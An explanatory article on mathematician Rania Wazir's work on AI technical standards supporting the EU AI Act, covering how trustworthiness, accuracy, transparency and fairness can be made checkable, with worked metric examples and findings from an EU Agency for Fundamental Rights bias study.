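# Rania Wazir on what trustworthy AI should mean in technical standards

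## Rania Wazir's work and the role of standards in the AI Act

Rania Wazir is a mathematician and data scientist who helps write technical standards for artificial intelligence, including some that support the AI Act, the European Union's law on AI systems (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689). A technical standard sets out how to build, test or describe a product. A committee of experts writes it, and national standards bodies then approve it. Companies and lawmakers often call AI systems "trustworthy", "transparent", "accurate" or "fair". Much of Wazir's committee work concerns what developers must do and document so that others can check whether such a description is true of a given system.

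### From data science for NGOs to the standards committees

Wazir, co-founder and chief technology officer of the Vienna company leiwand.ai, holds a bachelor's degree from Stanford and a doctorate from Brown, according to the company's biography of her, *Rania Wazir, PhD*. In a podcast interview with MOSTLY AI, a synthetic-data company, she said she moved from mathematics into data science to bring its tools to NGOs and civil society groups. She soon saw that the people doing this work, herself included, could not tell whether their product worked or did any good. A developer may start with a good intention, she said, but "how do I know that it did actually end up doing something good"? She turned to what is now called trustworthy AI to answer that question, and then to standards, looking for a specification against which developers could show that a product works.

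Since 2018 Wazir has monitored social media for Amnesty International Italy, studying how Twitter and Facebook affect human rights. IMA's *Rania Wazir*, an earlier biography, records that she also led the consortium that investigated bias in algorithms for the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights. Human rights were therefore part of her work on AI before the AI Act existed.

The company grew out of a research project on fairness, and the founder of the project's lead partner became Wazir's co-founder. Wazir told MOSTLY AI that technical expertise alone does not produce a trustworthy AI product, because somebody also has to understand how organisations work and how the product affects people. The staffing fits this view, with two social scientists on a team of nine, according to Wazir's slides for a July 2024 workshop, *EU AI Act and Standards* (2024).

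Wazir is an Austrian delegate to two standards committees, SC 42 and JTC 21. SC 42 (ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42) writes international AI standards for the world standards bodies ISO and IEC. It had published 44 standards and had 48 in development by July 2026, according to Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a Luxembourg government data sheet. CEN and CENELEC, two of the EU's recognised standards organisations, founded JTC 21, the European committee, in June 2021. It adopts international standards and also writes its own in support of EU law.

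By July 2024 Wazir was also project editor of two international standards:

- ISO/IEC 12792 classifies the information that different people need about an AI system. ISO (2025) published it in November 2025.
- ISO/IEC 23282 deals with how to evaluate systems that process human language. It was still a draft in February 2026, when the committee's newsletter, ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026), reported its approval "with comments".

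She is a contributor to a third project, prEN 18283 on managing bias ("prEN" marks a draft European standard). StandICT.eu, a programme that funds European experts to take part in standards work, supported her contribution with a short fellowship, according to its *Rania Wazir*. DIN, the German standards institute, lists the draft with the date November 2026 in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

A project editor influences a standard's text but does not decide it alone. In JTC 21, as the ETUC newsletter shows, the editor answers comments on a draft and circulates a revised version. Experts who dislike an answer can ask for reconsideration, and the group discusses those requests in a meeting. The committee is therefore responsible for every sentence in ISO/IEC 12792, even those Wazir may have drafted, so the standard is not a direct record of her opinions.

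The public record of Wazir's own opinions is thin. It includes the podcast interview, slides, short statements about her fellowships, biographies, event summaries, and reports on joint projects. The interview is the fullest of these sources and also the one whose date matters most. Wazir gave it while the AI Act was still under negotiation, with much of it "still up in the air", so her remarks there about the law concern a proposal.

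### From legal requirement to presumption of conformity

The AI Act places detailed requirements on high-risk AI systems, which are those used in ways the Act lists as dangerous to health, safety or fundamental rights, such as in hiring or law enforcement. The main burden falls on providers, who develop the systems and put them on the market. Deployers, who use the systems in their work, also have duties.

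Articles 9 to 15 set out the requirements for the systems themselves in broad terms. Article 15 requires an "appropriate level" of accuracy without giving a figure. Article 10 requires providers to look for possible sources of bias in their data and take steps to detect, prevent and reduce certain biases, but it does not specify which tests to run or what results would be good enough. *Standardised bias?*, a paper in the journal *Internet Policy Review*, points out that Article 10 leaves much of the technical detail to the standards bodies.

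The established way to fill this gap in EU product law is the harmonised standard, a European standard written at the European Commission's request that gives technical content to an EU law. Wazir told MOSTLY AI that a regulation needs standards, with their examples and requirements, to be "actually functional".

The European Commission sent CEN and CENELEC a standardisation request in 2023, based on the proposed AI Act, and replaced it in 2025 to match the final text. The new request, *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025), covers ten subjects: risk management, the governance and quality of datasets, record keeping through logging, transparency and information for users, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management (including monitoring after a system reaches the market), and conformity assessment, which means showing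 by testing, inspection, audit or certification that a product or process meets specified requirements.

Wazir's projects fall under three of these subjects. In her statement for StandICT.eu, she links the bias standard to the request on data, ISO/IEC 23282 to accuracy, and ISO/IEC 12792 to transparency.

The request also sets conditions that a harmonised standard must meet for the Commission to accept it. Where applicable, the standard must contain "objectively verifiable criteria and implementable methods to assess compliance". It also needs an annex, Annex Z, that matches its clauses to the requirements of the Act and states which relevant requirements it leaves out. These conditions come close to what Wazir was looking for in her NGO work, except that here the specification comes from a law.

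JTC 21 drafts the standards in working groups. Experts from industry, academia and civil society join through their national standards bodies. Commission officials attend as observers and advisers but do not draft, according to the European Commission's Q&A page, *Verständnis der Standardisierung des KI-Gesetzes*. The ETUC newsletter describes several drafts going to the Commission for a check before the next stage.

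The national members then comment on the draft in a public enquiry and vote on it. Approval depends on both the number of members in favour and a count weighted by population.

Drafts can fail at this stage, as the first standard to complete the route, EN 18286, did. It covers quality management, the procedures by which a provider controls how it develops and maintains its systems, and is not among the projects Wazir lists. Its enquiry closed at the end of January 2026. ETUC reported that the draft failed on both counts and drew 1,288 comments. The editor prepared answers, and the committee set aside five days in London in early March to deal with requests for reconsideration. CEN and CENELEC adopted the standard on 12 July, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*.

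A standard published by CEN and CENELEC gains its special legal effect only after the Commission publishes a reference to it in the Official Journal, the EU's official gazette. The Commission does this if it finds that the standard satisfies the requirements it aims to cover. It published the reference to EN 18286 by an implementing decision, and Digital Policy Alert gives 14 October 2026 as the date from which the harmonised standard applies.

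Once a standard's reference is published in the Official Journal, the law presumes that a product following the standard meets the requirements the standard covers. This is called the presumption of conformity. According to the European Commission, it moves the burden of proof to the public authorities, who must show that the product does not conform. A provider may choose another way to comply, but must then show that its method was adequate.

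A standard gives a presumption of conformity only for the requirements it covers. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) explains that EN 18286 supports Article 17, on quality management. A provider that follows it therefore gains no presumption about bias in its training data. iTeh Standards' *EN ISO/IEC 12792:2025* (2025) records that ISO/IEC 12792 is also a European standard, but it carries the presumption only if a reference to it is published in the Official Journal.

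The importance of a standard also depends on who does the checking. Wazir told MOSTLY AI that the Act, as then proposed, called for self-assessment except in very special circumstances. The Commission's request provides for both self-assessment by the provider and assessment with an outside body. When a provider assesses its own product, no outside assessor can object to a convenient choice of test. A detailed standard at least narrows that choice and gives an authority something definite to compare the paperwork with later.

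### The argument about small firms

Wazir argues for standards largely by pointing to the difficulties of small and medium-sized companies. The July 2024 slides present these difficulties as two questions: "Is this about my product?" and "What exactly has to be done?" The same slide lists high-level regulation and "an over-simplified view of the AI value-chain" as problems. The second problem probably concerns firms that buy a model or dataset and build on it, since a simple division into providers and deployers can be hard to apply to them.

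In the next slide, Wazir starts from what a company already has. The company should ask what quality controls are in place, what its own requirements and values are, and what is new because of AI. She then names four areas and marks each with the word "Standards": communication and transparency, testing, a view of the whole life cycle, and responsibilities and competences. On this approach, a company with decent quality control has already done some of the work needed to comply with the AI Act, and it can turn to the standards for the part that AI adds.

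In her statements for StandICT.eu, Wazir gives the economic reason for standards. Writing as co-founder of a start-up, she says that small firms often lack the resources to find suitable methods through their own research. A large company can pay a team to read the literature on bias and defend its choice of method, while a firm of nine people would have to take someone off the product to do it. Small firms therefore save the most if a committee does that research once and publishes the result. Wazir also expects standards to help make quality and fairness a selling point for AI products from the EU.

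Standards are much more useful for answering the second of the two questions than the first. None of the ten subjects in the Commission's request covers how to decide whether a system is high-risk, because the Act itself sets those rules. In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council, in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), rewrote the Act's definition of a "safety component", one of the terms on which the classification depends, because the old definition was not clear enough for providers to classify their systems.

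On the second question, Wazir has support from people outside her projects. For *European AI Standards* (2025), Kilian, Jäck and Ebel interviewed 23 European organisations that develop AI applications. The paper calls harmonised standards the "cornerstone" of efficient compliance with the Act. The same amending regulation attributes a heavier compliance burden than expected partly to the standards arriving late and partly to delays in setting up national supervision. If firms bear higher costs while they wait for standards, it is reasonable to think standards lower them.

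It is less certain how far standards lower costs for a very small company. A provider needs more than one standard, since each covers only part of the law, and it needs staff who can apply them. It may also have to buy the standards. ISO charges 181 Swiss francs for ISO/IEC 12792, for example. In March 2024 the EU's Court of Justice recognised an overriding public interest in the disclosure of harmonised standards, which may in time reduce the expense of buying them.

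EU institutions have treated cost as a problem that standards alone do not solve. The European Commission told CEN and CENELEC to take account of the costs of small and medium-sized firms, especially in quality management and conformity assessment. Parliament and the Council allowed all small and medium-sized firms to meet the quality management duty in a simplified way, an option previously limited to microenterprises. Wazir's claim about savings is still a forecast, since most high-risk duties do not apply before December 2027. The claim is plausible, but she made it when describing the expected impact of work she received funding for.

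She also has a commercial interest in the subject. Leiwand.ai sells consulting and training, and the slides list the AI Act and international standards among the company's topics. Wazir's list of past work includes two workshops from 2023, one on generative AI for the medical publisher Springer Medizin and one on trustworthy AI for the Mandel Foundation. Companies that need help with the Act are possible customers, and Wazir's place on the committees is presumably part of the reason to buy the firm's advice. Legal duties to test and document AI systems bring work to a firm like leiwand.ai, but standards as clear and simple as Wazir says she wants would let some of its potential clients manage without a consultant.

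## Making trustworthiness, transparency and accuracy checkable

### Two accounts of trustworthiness

Before a committee can require AI systems to be trustworthy, it needs a definition that someone can test a system against. Paul and Wazir (2022) compare two accounts of the word in *Internationale AI Standardisierung*, slides they prepared for Plattform Industrie 4.0, an Austrian industry network. Martina Paul chaired the Austrian committee that follows the work of SC 42 and JTC 21.

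ISO/IEC 22989, the international vocabulary for AI, defines trustworthiness as the "ability to meet stakeholder expectations in a verifiable way". The stakeholders of a diagnostic system, for example, include the hospital that buys it, the doctor who uses it and the patient. Paul and Wazir conclude that a system's trustworthiness depends on its stakeholders, whose perspectives and values may differ, and on whether someone can verify and validate it. The ISO definition mentions only verification, which in engineering means checking a product against its specification, and not validation, which means checking it against the use people need it for.

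The other account lists what people should be able to expect. The High-Level Expert Group on AI, which the European Commission appointed, derived its seven criteria from the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights: human oversight, robustness and safety, privacy and data governance, transparency, non-discrimination and fairness, social and environmental well-being, and accountability.

The ISO definition sets no such requirements. Suppose a benefits office wants a system that flags likely fraud quickly, and claimants want one that rarely accuses an honest person. If only the office's expectations are written down, a system can verifiably meet them and still treat claimants badly. The Expert Group's list rules this out in principle, because it includes fairness whether or not the buyer asks for it. But the list contains no tests, and Paul and Wazir ask what exactly its criteria mean, how to implement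 them, and how anyone can guarantee that a system meets them.

The final AI Act also lists the seven criteria without turning them into tests. In the adopted text from the Council of the EU, they appear in a recital, an introductory paragraph that explains the law but sets no rules. The recital presents them as non-binding principles, describes six in a sentence each and does not explain accountability.

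Paul and Wazir also ask how trustworthiness relates to quality, which another ISO standard defines as "conformance to specified requirements". Quality in this sense is easier to check because the requirements are already written down, but a system can meet all of them even if they don't take patients into account.

A committee specifies much of what a harmonised standard requires. Large companies employ most of the experts in CEN and CENELEC working groups, according to *Inclusive AI governance* (Galvagna, 2023), a discussion paper for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute. Chiara Giovannini of ANEC, which represents consumers in European standardisation, told Galvagna about a committee that set maximum surface temperatures for household appliances. ANEC had gathered evidence from burns hospitals that the existing limits were unsafe. Industry representatives preferred to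 keep them, and Giovannini thought this was because safer materials would have cost more. This is one participant's account, but it shows that verification does not settle whose expectations a standard should meet, even when anyone with a thermometer can check compliance.

"Verifiable" can also refer to very different kinds of evidence. Paul and Wazir give several examples:

- For a specified value, a laboratory can issue a test report showing that the product met it.
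- For a general requirement such as "safe", an inspector can report on the product's condition at the time of the examination.
- For a product line, a certifier can carry out yearly surveillance over three years and take samples from the market.
- For a principle such as inclusiveness in risk management, an assessor can check that a process exists by looking at paperwork, reports and the names of those responsible.

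The last of these is the weakest, because the assessor learns that the organisation has a procedure for involving people, but not whether their involvement changed anything. Paul and Wazir name four difficulties that AI adds: outputs that vary by chance, complex surroundings, change over time and use in automated decisions. An inspection report on a system that keeps learning could soon be out of date.

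### Accuracy and the rare disease

Accuracy looks easier to check than trustworthiness, since people already express it as a number. Paul and Wazir counted 13 uses of the word in the draft AI Act, seven in the preamble and six in the articles, and found no definition. SC 42 had published one in ISO/IEC TS 4213:2022, for systems that sort cases into classes. It divides the number of correctly classified samples by the number of all samples. For a test with two possible answers, this gives:

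Accuracy = (TP + TN) / (TP + TN + FP + FN)

TP and TN are true positives and true negatives, the cases the system gets right. FP and FN are false positives and false negatives, the cases it gets wrong.

Paul and Wazir apply the definition to a disease that affects 0.01% of the population. A system that answers "negative" for everybody is then 99.99% accurate. Among one million people, it is right about the 999,900 who are healthy but misses all 100 who have the disease.

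Recall, another common measure, makes the failure visible. It is the share of actual patients whom the system finds:

Recall = TP / (TP + FN) = 0 / 100 = 0

Recall is not enough by itself, because a system that labels everybody positive scores 100%. The table compares these two useless systems with a hypothetical detector that finds 90 of the 100 patients and wrongly flags 1% of healthy people.

| System | Patients found | Healthy people flagged | Accuracy | Recall |
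|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Always "negative" | 0 | 0 | 99.99% | 0% |
| Always "positive" | 100 | 999,900 | 0.01% | 100% |
| Invented detector | 90 | 9,999 | about 99.00% | 90% |

The detector is less accurate than a system that always answers "negative". A hospital whose contract required 99.9% accuracy would have to reject the detector and accept the other system. That system would also have "quality" in the sense of conformance to specified requirements.

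The formula also works badly for other kinds of AI. A regression system predicts a quantity, such as the price of a house, and is almost never exactly right, so counting correct answers makes little sense. Paul and Wazir therefore turn to a broader definition in ISO/IEC TS 5723:2022, which defines accuracy as the closeness of results to the true or accepted values. They note that this does not necessarily make it clearer how to measure accuracy. Suppose one system misprices each of ten houses by €10,000, while another prices nine exactly right and misprices the tenth by €100,000. Both have the same average error, but the second is much less accurate for the owner of the tenth house.

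Machine translation is an even harder case, because a sentence usually has several good translations and no single true value. Paul and Wazir ask what accuracy would mean for a translation system, but do not answer the question.

SC 42 has since worked on both problems. ISO/IEC's draft *Performance measurement for AI classification, regression, clustering and recommendation tasks* will replace TS 4213. It extends the older document to regression, recommendation and clustering (grouping similar cases without ready-made labels).

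Wazir's other project on the committee, ISO/IEC 23282, covers natural language processing. DIN's *Evaluation methods for accurate natural language processing systems* (2026) gives its scope as measuring the quality of a system's results to judge whether the system suits its function. The standard includes numerical metrics and other evaluation methods, with guidance on selecting, applying and interpreting them. This partly answers the translation question. No one formula will work for every system, so the evaluator has to choose a method that suits the task. The text is still a draft and can change. DIN's *Evaluationsmethoden für die Genauigkeit von Systemen zur Verarbeitung natürlicher Sprache* (2026) dates the German draft edition to September 2026.

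Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to achieve an "appropriate level" of accuracy, but there is still no formula for determining that level. According to a recital, it depends on the system's intended purpose and the generally acknowledged state of the art. Providers must declare in the instructions for use the level of accuracy and the metrics they used. The Commission must encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods.

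The Act defines performance as the "ability of an AI system to achieve its intended purpose". JTC 21 repeats the definition in Part 1 of CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, a May 2026 draft on logging. By this definition, a system meant to find patients with a disease has no performance if it always answers "negative". Its provider could still truthfully declare an accuracy of 99.99%. To interpret this figure in the instructions, a hospital would have to know what the metric leaves out and how common the disease was in the test data.

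Wazir returned to the subject in a later webinar. According to *7. Webinar AI Use Cases & Future Skills*, a summary by the organiser, Plattform Industrie 4.0, raw accuracy is often insufficient, and it matters more whether a system reliably performs its intended task while treating different user groups fairly.

The European standard on accuracy will be Part 4 of CEN/CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework*. It will give requirements and guidance for all sectors, so it can hardly set the same accuracy figure for a tumour detector and a program that sorts job applications. It is also far from finished, since the German project for it began only on 4 August 2026, according to DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework*.

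### Transparency as disclosure

A well-chosen metric is of little use to people who cannot find out how the provider measured it. Wazir told MOSTLY AI that transparency means disclosure, which can start with very simple questions about what the system is supposed to do, what function its developers optimised, how they tested it and how they chose the test criteria. In the disease example, honest answers about the test and its criteria would expose the system that always answers "negative".

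Disclosure begins long before a product reaches its users, because developers need information from whoever supplies the data, and testers need information from developers. For a dataset, Wazir would want to know who collected it and why, who paid for it, which population it came from, who labelled it and what instructions they followed. Without such a record, she said, a developer pretends that there was only one way to collect and label the data. The record also helps the next developer decide whether the dataset suits another purpose.

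Wazir said that too much information can be as bad as none, and that a company that documents its work can still decide what to disclose to whom. She thinks details of the dataset should go to developers and perhaps to an auditor, while consumers need to know that an audit took place, or that the information reached the people who needed it to build the product.

This division is sensible, but it makes the consumer depend on the auditor. When a provider assesses itself, the consumer can learn only that the provider was satisfied with its own work.

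She also doubted that companies would volunteer much information. They may want to protect trade secrets or avoid admitting to gaps in their risk or quality management. If disclosure is expensive and no law requires it, she said, a company will probably not do it. The AI Act now requires some disclosure for high-risk systems, with different information for different readers. Providers must keep technical documentation that others can use to assess compliance, and must give deployers instructions that cover the system's capabilities and limitations.

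Wazir separates transparency from explainability, though she admits the line is hard to draw. Transparency concerns the whole system, including how developers built it, how it fits into its surroundings and how it affects them. Explainability concerns which factors the system used to reach an outcome and how it combined them. In her comparison with physics, transparency would cover the experiments and background research that led somebody to propose a principle, and explainability would mean writing down the formula and showing how a conclusion follows from it.

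An explanation has to suit its reader. A developer may want to see the weights inside the model, while a user wants to know which factors influenced the result. Wazir considers explanations necessary in hiring and medicine because the decisions can affect a person's career or health. A rejected applicant might have access to a hiring system's full history and still not know why it rejected her.

Wazir warned that some explainability experts would object to her distinction between transparency and explainability, and the recital on the seven principles includes explainability in transparency. A provider that promises "transparency" should therefore say whether it means documents about the system, reasons for individual decisions, or both.

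The published version of the standard Wazir edited, ISO/IEC's *Transparency taxonomy of AI systems* (2025), stays close to the idea of disclosure. It describes transparency as the property that stakeholders receive relevant information about a system, and arranges that information on four levels:

- **Context:** the system's social and environmental setting, including labour practices and consumer needs.
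- **System:** its intended purposes, limitations and precluded uses, the organisation's governance and risk management, and the system's logging and testing.
- **Model:** the type of technology, the features it extracts from the input, the procedure for building it, the data used and the computing costs.
- **Dataset:** where the data came from, their properties, biases and limitations, and how people prepared and maintain them.

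In 2022, when the project was at an early stage, Paul and Wazir asked whether transparency concerns a whole system or its components. They also asked whether it means documentation alone or access to code as well, and whether too much of it could conflict with security or privacy. The four levels address the question about components. The standard also has an item for access to a system's internal elements and a clause on constraints on disclosure. Another item covers comparison with alternative systems. If a provider used it to compare its diagnostic product with one that always answers "negative", an accuracy figure of 99.99% would no longer look impressive.

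However, which items are needed depends on the system and the stakeholders, so two providers could use the same headings and disclose very different amounts of information.

### The objection from fundamental rights

The AI Act protects fundamental rights as well as health and safety, but Gornet and Maxwell (2024) argue in *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards* that no standard can certify that a system respects those rights. A product safety standard can set a threshold, for example for resistance to fire. A threshold is much harder to set for AI, because test results depend heavily on the situation and the training data. A threshold for discrimination would also raise a legal problem, because it would amount to a permitted level of discrimination. Whether a practice violates somebody's rights depends on the circumstances, and Gornet and Maxwell hold that a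 judge must decide it.

Even the choice of a measure can favour one group of people over another. Gornet and Maxwell give the example of face recognition. A system can match two different people by mistake or fail to recognise the same person in two pictures. False matches can lead the police to accuse an innocent person, while failed matches can repeatedly shut someone out of a building they are entitled to enter. Making a system stricter usually reduces the first error and increases the second, so a committee that prescribed a measure of only one error would favour the people harmed by that error over those harmed by the other.

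Some people who write the standards have similar doubts. Ansgar Koene, who represented the British standards body in JTC 21, told Galvagna that experts "dance around" the meaning of an appropriate level of accuracy because they feel they have no right to define it. They concentrate on procedures and documentation that let public authorities check a system against their own thresholds. David Filip, who led the ISO working group on AI trustworthiness, said a committee could determine how to minimise the number of workers killed by machinery, but not how much intrusion into a worker's privacy is acceptable to prevent an injury.

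Galvagna interviewed only a small number of experts, while the Act was still a draft, and at least one later text requires more than paperwork. JTC 21's draft on logging requires providers to consider whether a possible harm is irreversible. If it is, they must keep the logs for as long as it takes to identify the harm and attribute it. The committee tied a definite duty to a feature of the risk that an assessor can examine, without having to decide how much harm is acceptable.

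Wazir and these critics hold similar views on disclosure. Gornet and Maxwell want standards to provide a common vocabulary, ways of measuring and means of disclosure, so that regulators and judges can decide particular cases. A regulator who knows which metric a provider chose, and what data it was applied to, can challenge that choice instead of having to take the provider's word.

Gornet and Maxwell expect harmonised standards always to aim at thresholds, because complying with them gives a presumption of conformity with the law. They also fear that people will take the CE mark, which providers must put on high-risk systems, as evidence that a system respects fundamental rights. People already misread the mark as a guarantee of quality, and some breast implants that carried it were seriously defective. The transparency standard defines attestation as a statement that someone has demonstrated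 that specified requirements are fulfilled, and notes that such a statement does not by itself provide a legal guarantee.

Verification can show whether a provider's claim is true, and disclosure lets outsiders dispute the test behind it, but neither settles what to do when stakeholders want different things. James Davenport, another British representative, pointed out to Galvagna that a computer program needs some answer. If the law and the standards don't give one, the provider decides. Galvagna suggests that the Commission could fill the gap with its own specifications, or that a benchmarking institute could take up the questions JTC 21 avoids. The benchmarks mentioned in Article 15 would help only partly, because they concern how to measure accuracy, not how much is enough.

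In the disease example, a standard could require the provider to report both recall and false alarms. The hypothetical detector flags about 111 healthy people for every patient it finds. Whether that is acceptable depends on how dangerous the disease is and what the follow-up examination involves. A patient may well disagree with the hospital that pays for the examinations.

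## Why fairness cannot be reduced to one measurement

### Two senses of "bias"

An AI system can be called biased in either of two senses, which Paul and Wazir quote from the Oxford English Dictionary. Bias can be a prejudice for or against a person or group, especially an unfair one, or a systematic distortion of a statistical result by a factor that the calculation did not allow for. A poll that reaches too many pensioners is biased in the statistical sense, even if the pollsters are not prejudiced against younger people.

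The next slide shows only "1,5 Jahre +", the year and a half or more that SC 42 needed to settle on a definition of bias. The committee published it in 2021 in a technical report, ISO/IEC TR 24027, and used it again in 2022 in its vocabulary, ISO/IEC 22989. It defined bias as a "systematic difference in treatment" of certain objects, people or groups compared with others. According to a note, treatment means any kind of action, including perception, representation, prediction and decision.

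A bias in this sense need not be wrong. *Bias in Algorithms* (2022), a report by the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) on research by a consortium led by Wazir, gives a harmless example. A model that sorts fruit has to lean towards calling round, orange objects oranges to tell them from pears. A lender's system that turns down people without an income also treats groups differently, and so does one that turns down women. The definition fits all three, so an assessor who finds a bias must still decide whether it is wrong.

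Fairness cannot be reduced to one measurement partly because discrimination in law depends on whether a system puts people at a disadvantage because of a protected characteristic, such as sex or ethnic origin, and whether there is a justification. FRA mentions a program that picks the next song from a playlist. Its choices may differ between men and women, but hearing songs in another order is hardly a disadvantage. An age limit for a physically demanding job may be a disadvantage but a justified one. A system that never receives anybody's ethnic origin can still discriminate through a proxy, which is a neutral-looking fact, such as a name or a neighbourhood, that is closely linked to ethnic origin.

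The technical report also describes a fair result as one that respects "established facts, beliefs and norms" and does not come from favouritism or unjust discrimination. Brent Mittelstadt quotes this description in *How to use the Artificial Intelligence Act to investigate AI bias* (2024), a guide for Europe's national equality bodies, the public institutions that deal with discrimination. Mittelstadt objects that the description leaves much room for interpretation, because somebody still has to decide which discrimination is unjust. Established norms are also a doubtful guide, since some of them put groups at a disadvantage in the first place. The AI Act does not define bias.

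### Wazir's approach and the fAIr by design project

Wazir told MOSTLY AI that people disagree about what is fair, and that a developer has to ask each time what fairness means in the situation at hand. The developer should find out who will use the system and whom it will affect, define fairness for that use, and disclose the definition. Others can then trace the steps and check that the developer kept to the definition. Wazir was amazed at how many people start building an AI system without asking whom it will affect. She regards this as a failure of product quality as well as fairness.

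Wazir thinks fairness is very hard to achieve without transparency, but that a developer can be transparent without being fair. For example, they could openly report that the data were biased and that fixing them was not a priority. She says the consumer can then decide whether to use the system anyway. This helps a customer choosing between products, but not a job applicant, because the employer chooses the system.

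Another limit of Wazir's approach is that an outsider can check that a developer followed its own definition of fairness without checking whether the definition was good. Developers who consult the people affected are less likely to choose a bad definition, which is one reason she wants social scientists on the team as well as programmers.

She and her partners worked on such a procedure in fAIr by design, a research project that ran from April 2021 to March 2024. *fAIr by design*, the project record from the Austrian funding agency FFG, lists eight partners, including two universities, Wazir's own business, and the consultancy winnovation, which coordinated the project. Data scientists, social scientists and lawyers were to develop a process for building non-discriminatory AI and a toolbox of methods to go with it.

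Wazir described four use cases in the interview, with organisations that ranged from a start-up to an NGO:

- a project in health
- a project in transport
- work with text for public radio
- complex mathematical optimisation, which some people would not call AI

The funding record lists five planned use cases but names four fields as examples: education, human resources, media and health. It does not explain the difference.

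One test would not work for all four projects. In health, fairness might mean that a system overlooks an illness no more often in women than in men. For radio texts, it might mean that a program handles a regional dialect as well as the standard language. The team therefore began at the inception of each project and asked what each phase of development needed for the final product to be fair. Wazir found that some steps were the same in every project: identifying the stakeholders, recording decisions and the reasons for them, and testing at set stages. But the choice of test depended on the technology and the application.

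The funding record lists the project as completed but describes only its aims, so it is not evidence that products built this way treat people more fairly.

### Equal accuracy, unequal treatment

An invented example shows why the choice of test matters. An employer uses an AI system to select applicants from two groups of 1,000 people, each with 100 qualified applicants. In group A, the system accepts 90 qualified applicants and 90 unqualified ones. In group B, it accepts 40 qualified applicants and 40 unqualified ones.

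| Measure | Group A | Group B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Accuracy (all correct decisions) | 90% | 90% |
| Recall (qualified applicants found) | 90% | 40% |
| Accepted applicants who are qualified | 50% | 50% |
| All applicants accepted | 18% | 8% |

Accuracy is the same for both groups because it counts every mistake equally. The system overlooks 50 more qualified people in group B but accepts 50 fewer unqualified ones, so it makes 100 mistakes in each group. The employer has no reason to notice a problem, since half of the people it accepts from each group are qualified. The qualified applicants in group B lose out, and of these measures, recall shows this most directly.

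Recall alone cannot measure fairness, because the employer could make recall equal by finding only 40 qualified people in group A as well, which would help nobody in group B.

Measures can also conflict. Suppose a third group of 1,000 contains 300 qualified people, and the system makes errors at the same rates as in group A: it finds 90% of the qualified and wrongly accepts 10% of the rest. It then accepts 270 qualified and 70 unqualified applicants, so 79% of those it accepts are qualified, compared with 50% in group A. The general formula is:

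Share of accepted who are qualified = r × p / (r × p + f × (1 − p))

A hiring system may find the same share of qualified people in two groups and accept the same share of unqualified people in each. If the groups differ in the proportion of their members who are qualified, the share of accepted people who are qualified must also differ, unless the system accepts no unqualified people or finds no qualified ones. An employer with an imperfect system then has to choose between equal error rates and an acceptance that is equally likely to mean that a person is qualified in either group, and more careful programming cannot remove that choice.

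### The study for the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights

The consortium of data scientists and lawyers tested these problems on working algorithms in a study designed by FRA. FRA also did further analysis and wrote the report, so the conclusions are the agency's. *Bias in Algorithms*, leiwand.ai's account, similarly concludes that there is no "quick fix" for discrimination by AI.

The researchers simulated predictive policing in a city where an algorithm uses crime records to predict where crime will happen, and the police send patrols there. The records include crimes that victims report and crimes that patrols observe, so the patrols produce new data for the algorithm. The researchers assumed that only a third of crimes entered the records and that a police visit made detection five times as likely.

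The researchers began with two districts that had the same true crime rate but received 20% and 80% of the patrols. When a simple rule sent patrols in proportion to recorded crime, the split did not change. When they used naive Bayes, a basic machine-learning method, the district that started with more patrols had all of them after about 40 weeks. They also ran the naive Bayes version ten times with patrols split equally at the start. One district still ended up with every patrol each time, after anywhere from 75 to more than 400 weeks. Purely by chance, this happened to each district in five of the runs.

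A larger simulation had 25 districts with equal true crime rates, but the historical records showed more crime in five of them. Within a simulated year, the predictions rose for those five and fell for the others. The researchers then supplied records that matched the true crime rates, and the algorithm still came to overestimate crime in the top five.

A fairness test on the first day would have missed much of this, and in the run with an equal start there was nothing yet to find. Later tests could also mislead, because police find more crime where they patrol more, and the new records appear to confirm the prediction. FRA sees the same danger in lending, because a bank never learns whether the people it rejected would have repaid.

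Technical limits on extreme predictions had some success in the simulations, and equal rates of crime reporting also helped. But the city was invented, and the simulations included no human officer who could question a prediction. The study shows how such a loop can form, but not how often one forms in real police forces.

The consortium also built nine models to detect offensive posts, three each in English, German and Italian. The simplest type used only the words in a post. The others also used relationships between words, or a language model trained on other text. Researchers or volunteers had already labelled the training posts as offensive or not. The roughly 108,000 Italian posts came from Amnesty International Italy, for which Wazir has monitored social media.

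To test the models, the team wrote template sentences such as "I am …" and "I hate all …" and filled the gap with different identities. Only that word changed, so any difference in the results had to come from it. The team collected more than 110,000 predictions. For each language, the table gives the three models' average predicted probability that a plain "I am …" sentence was offensive.

| Identity | English | German, masculine | Italian, masculine | Italian, feminine |
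|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Christian | 5% | 21% | 34% | 43% |
| Buddhist | 11% | 18% | 30% | 30% |
| Jewish | 33% | 18% | 67% | 47% |
| Muslim | 72% | 23% | 78% | 90% |

The models wrongly flagged 60% of all harmless English sentences containing terms for Muslims, 51% of those containing "gay" and 38% of those containing "Jew". FRA attributes this partly to the training posts, in which these words often appeared in abuse. Language resources built from other text sometimes reduced the error, but in English, the models that used word relationships did worse on "Jew" than the simplest models.

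The models that were oversensitive to these three terms also caught more of the abuse that contained them. They missed about 11–20% of the offensive sentences about these groups, but around half of those about most others. On a platform with such a filter, Muslims would have more harmless posts removed and see less abuse. It is hard to say in general whether this treats them better or worse. FRA suggests that flagging almost every post with the word "Muslim" may be acceptable if trained people read each one before acting. But if the platform deletes flagged posts automatically, it removes harmless posts because people named their religion in them.

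The test sentences were artificial, and the research team itself decided which were offensive. FRA warns that the patterns may not appear in other systems.

### What later tests of language models found

The nine models are now dated, because platforms and researchers increasingly use large language models for this work. Wazir expected bias to become harder to find in the newer models. She told MOSTLY AI that when developers detect one kind of bias with a simple test and retrain the model to pass it, they may only hide the bias from that test. She had asked a chatbot to complete "Daniel is to secretary as Sue is to what?", and it changed Daniel into an executive and made Sue the secretary.

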